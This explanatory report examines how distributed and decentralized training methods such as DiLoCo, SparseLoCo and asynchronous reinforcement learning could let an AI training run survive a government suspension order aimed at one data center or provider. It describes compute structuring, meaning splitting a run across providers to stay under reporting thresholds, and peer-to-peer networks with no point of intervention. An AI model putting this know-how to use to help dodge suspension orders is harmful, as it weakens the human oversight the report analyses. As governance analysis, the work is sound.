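# Distributed and Decentralized AI Training as an Obstacle to Suspension Orders

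## What is a suspension order, and why does it matter where a model is trained?

A suspension order is a binding instruction from a government or court to temporarily stop training an AI model or supplying computing power for it. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialized chips or more. For years, developers kept those chips together in one large data center, so an authority that could find the building could stop the training. Newer training methods need far less communication between machines, and some companies now spread a single model's training across several sites. An order to one data center may therefore stop only part of the training.

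### Training runs and the companies behind them

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training finds useful values for the weights. Chips take in a batch of data, often text from the internet, calculate how to adjust the weights so that the model fits the batch slightly better, make the adjustment, and repeat with the next batch. The full computation that produces one model is called a training run. Large runs last weeks or months, and some have taken about 90 days.

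The chips that do this work, AI accelerators, handle the arithmetic of neural networks much faster than ordinary processors. In a conventional run, they share their updates several times a second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. This is a strong reason to put them in one site and connect them with very fast cables.

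The software also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the state of training from which the run can resume. If machines fail, the developer loses only the work done since the last checkpoint. If a government order idles the machines for a month, the developer can likewise resume from the last checkpoint afterwards, provided someone still has the file.

A training run may involve several companies. The developer decides what to train and controls the computation, while a provider supplies the machines. At the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, two companies share the provider's role. The Decoder reported during construction that Crusoe would operate the facility and that Oracle would lease it for 15 years and supply the hardware. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centers, lists Oracle as the owner of the chips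 and OpenAI as their user, and estimates the site's capacity at about a million Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI could presumably halt a run there by ending the job, Oracle by cutting off OpenAI's access to the chips, and Crusoe by shutting down the building.

AI developers often don't own the hardware they use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of theirs and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, however, belong to parent companies with very large stocks of chips, so the developer and its main hardware provider are in the same corporate group.

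### Two forms of order

A government can order the developer to stop. The developer controls the job at every site, so it can end the whole run on its own. The nearest real case concerned access to finished models, not training. On June 12, 2026, a US government directive barred all foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and the company disabled both for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions within three weeks, though the more powerful model came back only for US organizations with federal approval, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

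A single letter to Anthropic was enough to secure compliance, even though the company rents nearly all of its hardware. But this depended on Anthropic's willingness to obey a directive it publicly disputed. A developer determined to finish a training run might not obey, and outsiders would find it harder to check on training than on a product with hundreds of millions of users.

The other form of order goes to a provider. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that companies supplying computing power should act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks do under rules against money laundering. One of the four roles they describe is enforcement, which means restricting access to computing power for customers who break the rules. A provider could close the customer's account, disconnect the machines from the network or switch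 them off, all without the developer's consent. Heim and colleagues also think that billing records and basic technical data would probably let a provider recognize a large training run and estimate how much computation it has used, which could help it identify the customer to cut off.

Disconnecting a data center from the grid does not necessarily cut off its power. In two recent events, on-site back-up power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that US authorities could not both quickly and lawfully stop an out-of-control AI system by cutting its electricity. The study deals with models in use, and it notes that the sites able to train a model are fewer, larger and more visible than those able to run one. But back-up power works the same way during training, and the Abilene campus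 has gas turbines on site.

*Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes a recent US order that authorized an electricity distributor to direct large customers onto their back-up supplies. The order protected the grid, but a data center can keep computing on back-up power. An order meant to stop a training run would therefore work better if it were addressed to whoever operates the building or owns the chips, rather than to the electricity company.

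### Why concentration favors orders to providers

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the fullest early case for acting through hardware. It lists four properties that make computing power easier to govern than data or algorithms: large installations are detectable, their owners can exclude users, the amount of computing power is measurable, and a small number of firms dominate key steps in making the chips.

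Exclusion, the ability to keep others from using a resource, matters most for a suspension order. A chip busy with one job cannot do another, and whoever holds it can disconnect it. Weights and training code lack this property because they are easy to copy, and deleting one copy leaves the others intact. An order against machines removes the capacity to continue a run, but not what the run has already produced.

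The largest sites have so far been fairly easy to detect. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers using satellite images, permits and knowledge of how data centers are built. Together they have 15.7 gigawatts of power capacity for computing equipment alone, and cooling and other overhead bring the total above New York City's peak demand. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 megawatts. But satellite images show a building and its cooling equipment, not what the chips inside are doing. A government needs the developer, the provider or an informant to tell it that a particular training run is under way.

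AI computing power also has few owners. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The location of the hardware helps the United States government in particular. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that about 75 percent of the computing performance in their data was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. Their data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, but they thought the overall distribution was broadly representative.

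Some proposals would deliberately increase this concentration. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) say that authorities must know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. One measure they list is gathering the hardware into a few secure, registered data centers, which they think would take significant effort but no basic technical advance.

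The leading training site in March 2025 needed about 300 megawatts. Pilz and colleagues calculated that, if the trend continued, the leading site in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, more than any existing industrial facility uses. They expected that companies might respond by dividing runs among several locations. The power demand that makes a training site conspicuous therefore also gives its owner a reason to split the next run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that training will remain visible at the level of a single cluster "increasingly fragile".

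Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research computing power, told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own data centers able to supply the computing power for a frontier training run, even if they combine several locations. A government could monitor a dozen companies, but stopping a run is harder because an order has to reach the right companies among them, and perhaps all of them at once.

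### Distributed and decentralized training

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, separate two situations that policy discussions often run together. Engineers used to call any run on several chips "distributed", a description that now fits every large model. In the newer vocabulary, distributed training uses physically distant pools of machines under one coordinating organization. Decentralized training uses machines that a community contributes, without a central coordinator. (Transformer's article uses "decentralized" for a company that splits a run among its own data centers, which is distributed training in these terms.) Kryś and colleagues sort runs by the number of parties that contribute and the number of places where the machines stand:

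| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralized: Grok 3, from xAI | Distributed: GPT-4.5, from OpenAI |
| **Many parties** | Multi-party centralized: no example yet | Decentralized: INTELLECT-1, from Prime Intellect |

INTELLECT-1 is a model of 10 billion weights, small by the standards of the leading companies. The startup Prime Intellect trained it on machines on different continents, connected by ordinary internet links. The term "decentralized" is partly aspirational. In conference slides on the same work, Kryś and colleagues list the absence of a central coordinator as still "to be achieved", and the paper states that no training protocol was fully decentralized as of mid-2025.

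In distributed training, the developer can still stop every site, so an order to the developer works in principle. Suspending a run through its providers is harder, because a provider that hosts a third of the run can switch off only that third and may not know from its own records that the other two thirds exist. A developer who wants to avoid attention can exploit this by compute structuring, which means dividing a run among cloud companies so that each part stays below a legal reporting threshold. The name comes from the practice of splitting bank deposits to escape money-laundering checks. A developer who splits a run only because no single site has enough electricity also leaves each provider with this partial view.

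Full decentralization would also remove the developer as a target for a suspension order. In the peer-to-peer networks Kryś and colleagues describe, anyone can join without approval, the machines coordinate directly, and when one fails the rest reorganize and continue. They write that such a network has "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". A government would have to find the contributors one by one, and some might be private individuals with gaming computers.

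The slides label an AI that nobody can shut down as speculative, and there are practical reasons to agree. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025 that training a frontier model across a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. For the most powerful models, then, distributed training is the more immediate problem.

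The two axes leave out who owns the machines, which matters a great deal to a suspension order. A developer that trains across its own three data centers and a developer that rents from three unrelated companies are both doing distributed training. A single legal notice may cover all of the first developer's sites, but the second developer has three providers, each with its own contract and lawyers, and possibly each in a different country.

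### An example with four providers

In a hypothetical case of the second kind, a developer plans a 100-day training run on machines rented from four companies. Provider A supplies 40 percent of the computing power, B 30 percent, C 20 percent and D 10 percent. A, B and C operate in the developer's country, and D's machines are abroad. Training methods that need little communication between sites let the four sets of machines carry out a single run.

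On day 40 the government orders A to stop supplying computing power to the run. A complies the same day. The order does not mention the developer or the other three companies, and none of them receives a copy.

Do the machines at B, C and D keep training? If they do, how much later does the run finish, and is the model any worse? The answers may depend on whether A also hosted the program that merges the sites' results or the storage for the latest checkpoint. The developer may also try to replace the lost 40 percent by renting more from B or going to a fifth company that doesn't know about the order. Would anyone outside the developer notice? It also matters whether the government's order named the developer, all four providers, or the run itself wherever it continues, and it is unclear what any of these orders could do about D.

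## How can one training run be split between distant sites?

In the four-provider example, what B, C and D can do without A depends partly on how the developer has divided the work. Developers usually give every site a full copy of the model and its own share of the data, then merge the copies at intervals. They can instead give each site only some of the model's layers. In one later stage of training, most sites can generate practice attempts while a few update the weights. With every method, exchanges between sites must be small or infrequent enough for the links to handle.

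### Data parallelism

Data parallelism is the standard way to train one model on many chips. Each replica holds all the model's weights and uses its own portion of every batch of training data to calculate a gradient, a list of numbers that shows the direction and strength of the adjustment to each weight. The replicas then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so they remain identical after every step. No replica can start the next step until the average is complete, so one slow link or failed machine delays all the others.

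This works well inside a data center. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that connections within a cluster can carry more than 200 gigabits per second, but those between distant data centers can drop to a few hundred megabits. Home connections are slower still, with typical upload speeds of about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that ordinary data parallelism at that speed would need about 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights.

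### DiLoCo

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, lets replicas train alone for many steps between merges. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it from federated averaging, which other researchers had developed for training models on phones without collecting the users' data. A replica here can be as large as a data center, and the chips inside it can go on using ordinary data parallelism among themselves. One round goes as follows:

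1. All M replicas start from the same weights, θ.
2. Replica i takes H inner steps on its own data and ends with weights θᵢ. It uses AdamW, the most common rule for turning gradients into adjustments of a language model.
3. The replica calculates its pseudo-gradient, the change in its weights since the last synchronization: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ
4. The replicas average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (1/M) Σ Δᵢ
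5. A second rule, the outer optimizer, uses this average to update the shared weights: v ← βv + Δ, and then θ ← θ − α(Δ + βv)
6. Every replica takes the new θ and begins the next round.

The outer optimizer in step 5 is gradient descent with Nesterov momentum. Here v is a running total of past changes, β sets how much of that total carries over to the next round, and α sets the size of the update. With α at 1 and β at 0, the formula averages the replicas' weights. Douillard and colleagues set α to 0.7 and β to 0.9.

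If a weight starts at 1.00 and two replicas move it to 0.90 and 0.94, their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. If v starts at zero, the first merge lowers the weight by 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08), or about 0.11. If the next round produces the same average change, the second merge lowers the weight by about 0.15, because v retains most of the earlier change. Momentum therefore makes weights move faster when successive rounds push them in the same direction.

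In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 512 million weights on eight replicas, with and without momentum. The loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, was 2.76 with momentum and 2.87 without it.

In their main experiment, Douillard and colleagues trained a model of 150 million weights on eight replicas that merged every 500 steps. It reached a perplexity (another measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 15.02. Ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of data and computation reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as often. Perplexity was only 2.9 percent worse when the replicas merged every 1,000 steps than when they merged every 50. The replicas could also train on quite different kinds of text, and the method allows each site to use a different type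 of chip, which helps a developer who takes whatever capacity several providers have free.

### How much data has to travel

For a model with 10 billion weights, one full exchange at 32 bits per weight sends 40 gigabytes, which takes 320 seconds over a link of 1 gigabit per second. INTELLECT-1, a model of this size trained across continents, needed about 23 seconds of computing per step, based on figures in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024). With ordinary data parallelism over such a link, its machines would have waited more than five minutes at each step and been idle 93 percent of the time.

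INTELLECT-1 instead merged every 100 steps and rounded each number to 8 bits. With those settings, each exchange sends 10 gigabytes and takes 80 seconds. Exchanges happen roughly every 38 minutes, so the machines are idle only about 3 percent of the time. Total traffic is 400 times smaller, because merging less often cuts it by a factor of 100 and rounding cuts it by a further factor of four.

The actual transfer time is somewhat longer because of how replicas calculate the average. They commonly pass data around a ring, once to add up the pseudo-gradients and once more to distribute the result. With M replicas, each sends 2(M − 1)/M times the size of the update, which approaches double as M grows. For eight replicas the multiple is 1.75, so the 80 seconds become 140. Jaghouar and colleagues measured a median of 103 seconds when all their machines were in the United States and 469 seconds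 when the ring crossed three continents.

Larger models need faster links. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated training a model with 405 billion weights, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 model. To keep the machines busy 95 percent of the time, ordinary data parallelism needed 324 gigabits per second between sites. DiLoCo needed 34 with a merge every 100 steps, and 13 with a merge every 300. Large data centers can plausibly obtain such links. A volunteer with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second would need 22 minutes to send even the 10 gigabytes of the smaller example, or 44 minutes if the ring doubles the amount of data sent.

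### Streaming DiLoCo

Plain DiLoCo still sends the whole update in one burst, and the replicas sit idle until the merge finishes. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) removes most of that burst and most of the waiting.

They divided the model into fragments of a few layers each and merged the fragments at different times. With two fragments that each train for 100 inner steps between merges, for example, the first merges at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. The link therefore carries only part of the model at once. In a 24-layer model with three layers per fragment, this cuts the peak load eightfold.

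Replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the merged version arrives a few steps later, each replica blends it with its own updated version. Delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2 percent, though Douillard and colleagues recommend no more than five. They also reduced each number they sent to 4 bits, without measurable harm.

The Streaming DiLoCo paper estimates that training a model of 1 billion weights on 250 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) over a 1-gigabit-per-second link would take 1,097 hours with ordinary data parallelism and under nine hours with Streaming DiLoCo. Both methods reached the same final loss, 2.45. The paper's simulations suggest that Streaming DiLoCo would keep machines busy 95 percent of the time on 1 to 5 gigabits per second, even for a model of 100 billion weights, because a larger model takes longer over each step,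 which leaves more time to send the updates. But most of the actual training runs used only two replicas, and none trained a model with more than 4 billion weights.

Training during the exchange also seems to depend on dividing the model into fragments. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to do it without fragments. The loss grew out of control in two runs of a model with 1.5 billion weights, after about 500 steps in one and about 900 in the other. Merging one fragment at a time probably keeps training stable as well as reducing the load on the link.

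### SparseLoCo

SparseLoCo, the method that Sarfi and colleagues propose, shrinks the update by sending only its largest entries. The obvious drawback is that a weight whose changes are always small would never get merged. Error feedback deals with this: each replica keeps a record, eᵢ, of everything it has not yet sent, and adds it to the next update. In each round the replica does the following:

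- It adds the new pseudo-gradient to what is left from earlier rounds: eᵢ ← βeᵢ + Δᵢ
- It picks the k largest entries in each block of weights and rounds them to 2 bits, which gives the message sᵢ.
- It subtracts what it is about to send from the record: eᵢ ← eᵢ − sᵢ

The replicas then average their messages and update the shared weights: θ ← θ − α × (1/M) Σ sᵢ. A small change that recurs for several rounds builds up in eᵢ until it is large enough to send. Unsent leftovers fade slowly because β is 0.95.

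In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used the method to train a model of 72 billion weights over the internet, and reported more than 146-fold compression. They divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent 64 entries from each, using 2 bits for each entry's value and 12 for its position in the block. Each block therefore took 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed to send every entry at 32 bits, which matches the reported compression. Merging only once every 30 steps reduced communication further.

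In the 10-billion-weight example, each replica's message would shrink from 40 gigabytes to about 0.27, and a home connection could upload it in 36 seconds. Each replica must download every other replica's message, because the replicas pick different entries and the sum of their messages is less compact than a single message. With eight replicas, each would download seven messages, which would take about 15 seconds at 1 gigabit per second.

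Sending less can make the model worse. Douillard and colleagues found that dropping entries hurt Streaming DiLoCo, though rounding them did not. Sarfi and colleagues also got worse results when they added top-k selection to ordinary DiLoCo, even with error feedback. Results improved only when they removed the outer momentum and used the error-feedback record in its place, since both accumulate past changes. In a small test with a 512-million-weight model on eight replicas, the resulting method, SparseLoCo, reached a loss of 2.70 with 17-megabyte messages, while DiLoCo reached 2.76 with 512-megabyte messages. SparseLoCo nearly matched ordinary data parallelism, which reached 2.69.

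### What splitting costs in quality

Replicas that train separately drift slightly apart, and averaging their changes usually gives a slightly worse result than training in step. The largest systematic measurement comes from Charles and colleagues, who trained models of up to 2.4 billion weights with one, two, four and eight replicas, tuning the settings separately for each. They then used the resulting patterns to choose settings for models of 4 billion and 10 billion weights. In all these runs, the replicas merged every 30 steps. The table shows how much higher or lower the final loss was than with ordinary data parallelism on the same amount of text.

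| Model size (weights) | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty grows with the number of replicas and shrinks as models get larger. It disappears with two replicas and seems to level off at about 0.3 percent with four, although the settings for the 10-billion-weight model were predicted, and direct tuning might have done better. The comparison also slightly understates the loss from splitting, because DiLoCo's outer optimizer improves results even when nothing is split. With a single replica, DiLoCo beat ordinary data parallelism at every size.

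Percentages of loss are hard to interpret, and a more useful measure is how much extra computation would make up the difference. Epoch AI reads the study as showing that going from one replica to eight costs about as much as cutting the training computation 1.5-fold. Charles and colleagues do not state this figure, but a formula they fitted to their results gives nearly the same answer:

L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

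Here L is the loss, N the number of weights and M the number of replicas. Raising M from 1 to 8 multiplies the loss by about 1.024. To offset that increase, N would have to be about 1.28 times as large. The study used 20 tokens of text per weight, so computation rises with the square of N, and the larger model would need about 1.6 times as much.

This is probably too high for large models, because the formula assumes that extra replicas do the same proportional harm at every size, while the table shows less harm at larger sizes. The measured gap between one and eight replicas at 2.4 billion weights is equivalent to needing about 1.3 times as much computation. The same conversion for four replicas at 10 billion weights, compared with ordinary data parallelism, gives about 6 percent more computation. If that held for the developer with four providers, the split would add about six days to the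 100-day run. That is a small delay for a developer who cannot find enough chips in one place or wants to avoid depending on a single provider.

Training is less efficient when it is split among many small participants. With a merge every 50 steps, Sarfi and colleagues found that the loss of DiLoCo on a 512-million-weight model rose from 2.81 with eight replicas to 2.93 with 32. Their own method lowered the loss with 32 replicas to 2.88 at best, compared with 2.69 for ordinary data parallelism. Epoch AI extends its estimate to 10,000 participants and finds that such a run would need about six times the computation of a centralized one. It calls this calculation naive, and no experiment has come near that number of replicas.

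More recent results suggest that the penalty with eight replicas may be smaller than the 2025 study implies. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), researchers at Google tested a newer version of the method that lets replicas run at different speeds. Eight replicas matched ordinary data parallelism on tests of text and image understanding for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights. In a longer run of the 5-billion-weight model, the average text score was 69.8 with eight replicas and 70.1 with ordinary data parallelism. However, test scores vary by chance from run to run, and this variation could easily hide a 1 percent difference in loss.

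Evidence from much larger models is less well controlled. Covenant-72B scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text, but Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the two models also differ in data and training recipe. Estimates of how much splitting would degrade the largest commercial models are extrapolated from controlled comparisons at 10 billion weights and below.

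### Dividing the layers

In all the methods so far, every site holds a complete copy of the weights. A developer can also split the model itself between sites. Neural networks consist of layers, and each layer passes its results, called activations, to the next. In pipeline parallelism, one site might hold the first 20 layers, a second site the next 20, and so on. Activations travel forward through the sites to produce a prediction, and gradients travel back so that each site can adjust its own layers. To keep all the sites busy, the developer feeds in many small portions of data one after another.

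When a model is split between sites, no site needs enough memory for the whole model, so people with ordinary gaming graphics cards can help train a large one. No site holds all the weights either, so a provider could not hand a complete checkpoint to the authorities, or to a rival developer, unless somebody had collected the pieces from the other sites.

This is difficult because the sites have to communicate during every step. Suppose each layer passes on 8,192 numbers per token, at 16 bits each, and a batch contains 4 million tokens. Each boundary between sites then carries about 65 gigabytes forward per step and a similar amount back. At 1 gigabit per second, sending the forward data alone would take almost nine minutes.

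The method is more practical than this suggests, for two reasons. First, the traffic between layers grows in proportion to a model's width, but the computation grows with the square of the width, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time in wider models. Second, the activations can be compressed. According to Epoch AI, Protocol Models, a method from the company Pluralis Research, cuts the traffic by up to 100 times by forcing each layer's activations into a form that can be described with far fewer numbers. Pluralis has used it to train a model with 8 billion weights, and has trained one with 7.5 billion through a network of volunteers.

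SWARM, an earlier method, is designed for unreliable machines. Several machines hold the same group of layers, and the system chooses a route through them during training. This duplication is essential because a model with a missing group of layers cannot make a prediction. Dong and colleagues explain that a fast machine can take work from several slower ones before it in the chain and pass its results to several slower ones after it. SWARM's designers trained a model of about 1 billion weights on 400 low-cost cloud chips that the provider could reclaim at any time.

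Developers can also split the arithmetic inside a single layer, but Dong and colleagues note that this needs so much communication that it rarely suits slower networks. In practice, a distant site gets either a full replica or a group of complete layers.

### Asynchronous reinforcement learning

The methods above were mostly designed for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then usually use reinforcement learning to improve the model's performance on tasks such as mathematics and programming. The model makes many attempts at each problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

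Much of the work in this stage is generating the attempts, which is easy to spread across sites. The sites that generate attempts do not need to exchange anything with one another. Each needs a recent copy of the weights and sends back text, and even a very long attempt is less than a megabyte. Only the sites that calculate the updates need fast connections among themselves.

Sending out the new weights is the slow part. A model of 32 billion weights at 16 bits takes up 64 gigabytes, and sending it at 1 gigabit per second takes more than eight minutes. Sites would waste much of their time if they had to wait for the latest version. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they keep generating with an older version, often two to five updates behind, while the new one is being sent. The attempts come from a slightly outdated model, and the updating sites have to run them through the current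 weights before using them for training.

Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines or groups of machines helped train an existing model with 32 billion weights. In late 2025, Epoch AI called INTELLECT-2 the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run to date. The system discarded groups of attempts that had all scored the same, because they did not indicate which way to adjust the weights. Discarding them increased the number of attempts needed per update and moved even more of the work to the generating machines, which together used four times as much computation as the machines that updated the weights.

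## Which training runs are really spread across providers or countries?

In late 2026, the largest training runs often fill several buildings and sometimes several sites, but in the best-documented cases a single company seems to have supplied all the machines. Independent contributors also train models together over the internet, but their runs use a thousandth or less of the computation of the largest ones. The hypothetical developer with four providers falls between these two cases. OpenAI and Anthropic have contracts with enough cloud companies to split a run that way, but none of the best-documented frontier runs appears to have been split among providers.

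### Several sites of one company

Google trained its first Gemini models, released in 2023, "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites", as Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, put it. According to *multicluster training*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's supercomputing website, Google grouped its own chips into "superpods" of 4,096, placed one replica of the model in each, and connected the superpods within and between data centers. The replicas merged their gradients at every step. This was ordinary data parallelism over a longer distance, and it depended on Google's own fast network.

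OpenAI confirmed that it used several clusters to train GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. It credited Microsoft's Azure supercomputers at the time, so it probably had one provider. A paper OpenAI helped to write on power use in training describes single jobs that take up most of a data center, or even several data centers on the same electricity grid.

Meta has published more detail. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips in several. Meta used data parallelism between buildings because the chips can send the updates for one layer while still calculating those for the next. About 11 percent of all traffic passed between buildings.

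Meta's version of data parallelism also divides the weights among the chips, which fetch the parts they need from one another. Some chips fetched parts from other buildings, so a single building probably did not hold a complete copy of the model, whereas every DiLoCo replica does.

Llama 4 was trained across multiple buildings within about 17 kilometers of one another. In 99 percent of cases, a message between them took no more than 85 microseconds, and light takes about 5 microseconds to travel through a kilometer of optical fiber. A court would probably treat the run as being in one place.

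Li and colleagues at Meta write that no single location can power hundreds of thousands of chips working in step, and that the next models may need millions. They are preparing to train models across regions more than 200 kilometers apart, and have built a test system with up to 500 kilometers of fiber wound on spools.

They consider only methods that leave the result of training unchanged, so that the model teams do not have to deal with side effects. This excludes DiLoCo and the compression methods that usually go with it. Meta, at least, does not seem to have adopted these techniques for its main training runs by May 2026, although they make a run easiest to spread over slow links. Rich Miller, who writes the newsletter *Data Center Richness*, likewise describes frontier training in 2026 as typically synchronous and concentrated on large campuses.

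Electricity is the main reason to expect training runs to become more spread out. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* proposes smaller data centers in different grid regions, near power plants that each have a few hundred megawatts to spare. It cites the head of NextEra, the largest US utility, who said that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, November 2026) reported that power and cooling limits were already pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centers. Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks to join distant regions.

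In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had connected its Fairwater data center in Atlanta to another in Wisconsin so that the two could work on the same training job. Scott Guthrie, who runs its cloud business, had earlier said that the network between its AI data centers could carry up to 400 terabits per second. That is more than a thousand times what ordinary data parallelism needed in the largest simulation by Charles and colleagues, although Guthrie's figure appears to cover the whole network, not a single link. Guthrie also said that the network connects data centers around the world, so a run could in principle leave the United States and still be on Microsoft's machines.

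The research firm SemiAnalysis has suggested that Google could link its data centers in Ohio with those in Iowa and Nebraska to supply several gigawatts for training a single model.

Smaller companies have begun to sell linked sites too. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises a system from the provider WhiteFiber that joins data centers over 83 kilometers of fiber and presents them to the customer as one cluster. WEKA supplies the storage and has a commercial interest in the product, but the advertised round trip of 0.9 milliseconds is plausible, because light in fiber would take about that long.

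All these arrangements would complicate an order that named a building, but an order to Google, Meta, Microsoft or WhiteFiber could still cover every site the company runs in the issuing country.

### Several companies under one developer

OpenAI and Anthropic both rent computing power from several companies. OpenAI uses Microsoft's data centers and Oracle's chips at Abilene, and in November 2025 it signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon. In January 2026, The Next Platform reported a further $10 billion deal with the chipmaker Cerebras for inference, which is running a model rather than training it.

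Anthropic uses Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana. It was one of the largest in the world at the end of 2025, when Epoch AI estimated its capacity at about 300,000 H100 equivalents. In October 2025 Anthropic announced an agreement to use up to a million of Google's chips, and a month later it committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

These contracts do not show that any developer has split a single run between two companies' machines. When Anthropic announced the agreement with Google, it still called Amazon its primary training partner, which suggests that it gives different jobs to different providers. Google and Meta trained Gemini and Llama 4 on their own networks, and OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 only on Microsoft's. But developers publish little about where they train. One could have trained a newer model across two clouds without outsiders knowing,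 so the lack of a known example is weak evidence that it has not happened.

Training runs spread across providers might be rare for practical reasons. The multi-site runs at Google and Meta merged updates at every step over private fiber. To do the same across two cloud companies, a developer would have to get competitors to connect their networks at very high capacity. The companies may also supply different chips, as Amazon and Google do to Anthropic. DiLoCo can combine different chips and needs far less network capacity, but the developer then has to maintain software for each kind of chip and accept some uncertainty about the model's quality. Li and colleagues list mixed hardware as one of the things that complicate training even inside Meta.

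Reinforcement learning runs are more likely to be spread across several providers. Generating practice attempts is a form of inference, so a developer could do it on capacity rented to serve customers, perhaps when fewer of them are active. This would not require any special link between the providers.

The published examples are still small. Prime Intellect used hundreds of separate machines for INTELLECT-2, but did the reinforcement learning for its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

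### Two sites 9,000 miles apart

A November 2026 run by the AI company Core Automation is closer to cross-border training. The company says it trained a model of roughly 32 billion weights across two sites about 9,000 miles apart, connected by a 25-gigabit-per-second link. At that distance, the sites are almost certainly in different countries.

A signal takes about 72 milliseconds to cover 9,000 miles of fiber, about 850 times as long as a message between Meta's buildings took. The link's capacity is a tighter limit. A full set of updates for 32 billion weights, at 32 bits each, is 128 gigabytes and would take 41 seconds to send, or 20 seconds at 16 bits each. Ordinary data parallelism would have left the chips idle for much of each step, so the two sites must have exchanged data rarely, compressed it, or both.

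The model is about a thirteenth the size of the largest Llama 3, and the run does not show that a frontier developer could do the same with a much larger one. But it makes the foreign provider in the four-provider example more realistic. A link of 25 gigabits per second is modest for a large data center, and Charles and colleagues measured almost no loss in quality with two sites at 10 billion weights. If the same developer controls both sites, an authority in its home country can order it to stop the run. An authority in the other country may have only the local provider to act against.

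### Many independent contributors

Volunteers have trained models together for several years. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a 2021 project in which volunteers with consumer hardware took 22 days to finish a run that would have taken more than three months on a standard eight-chip server. Later runs are much larger. The table below compares five of them with Meta's Llama 2 70B.

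The table gives total computation in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so training a model with 10 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The figure for Protocol Model 8B is Epoch AI's range for the largest runs of its time. The last two columns show the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Dashes mark missing figures.

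| Run | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Participants | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 groups of 8 chips, by approval | 32.7 | 44.8 |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | By approval | 24.2 | 31.1 |
| Protocol Model 8B (2025) | 8 billion | – | 0.6–6 × 10²³ | – | – | – |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 at a time, at least 70 in all; open | 67.1 | 56.8 |
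| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines; open | – | – |
| Llama 2 70B (2023), for comparison | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | One company | 65.6 | 57.4 |

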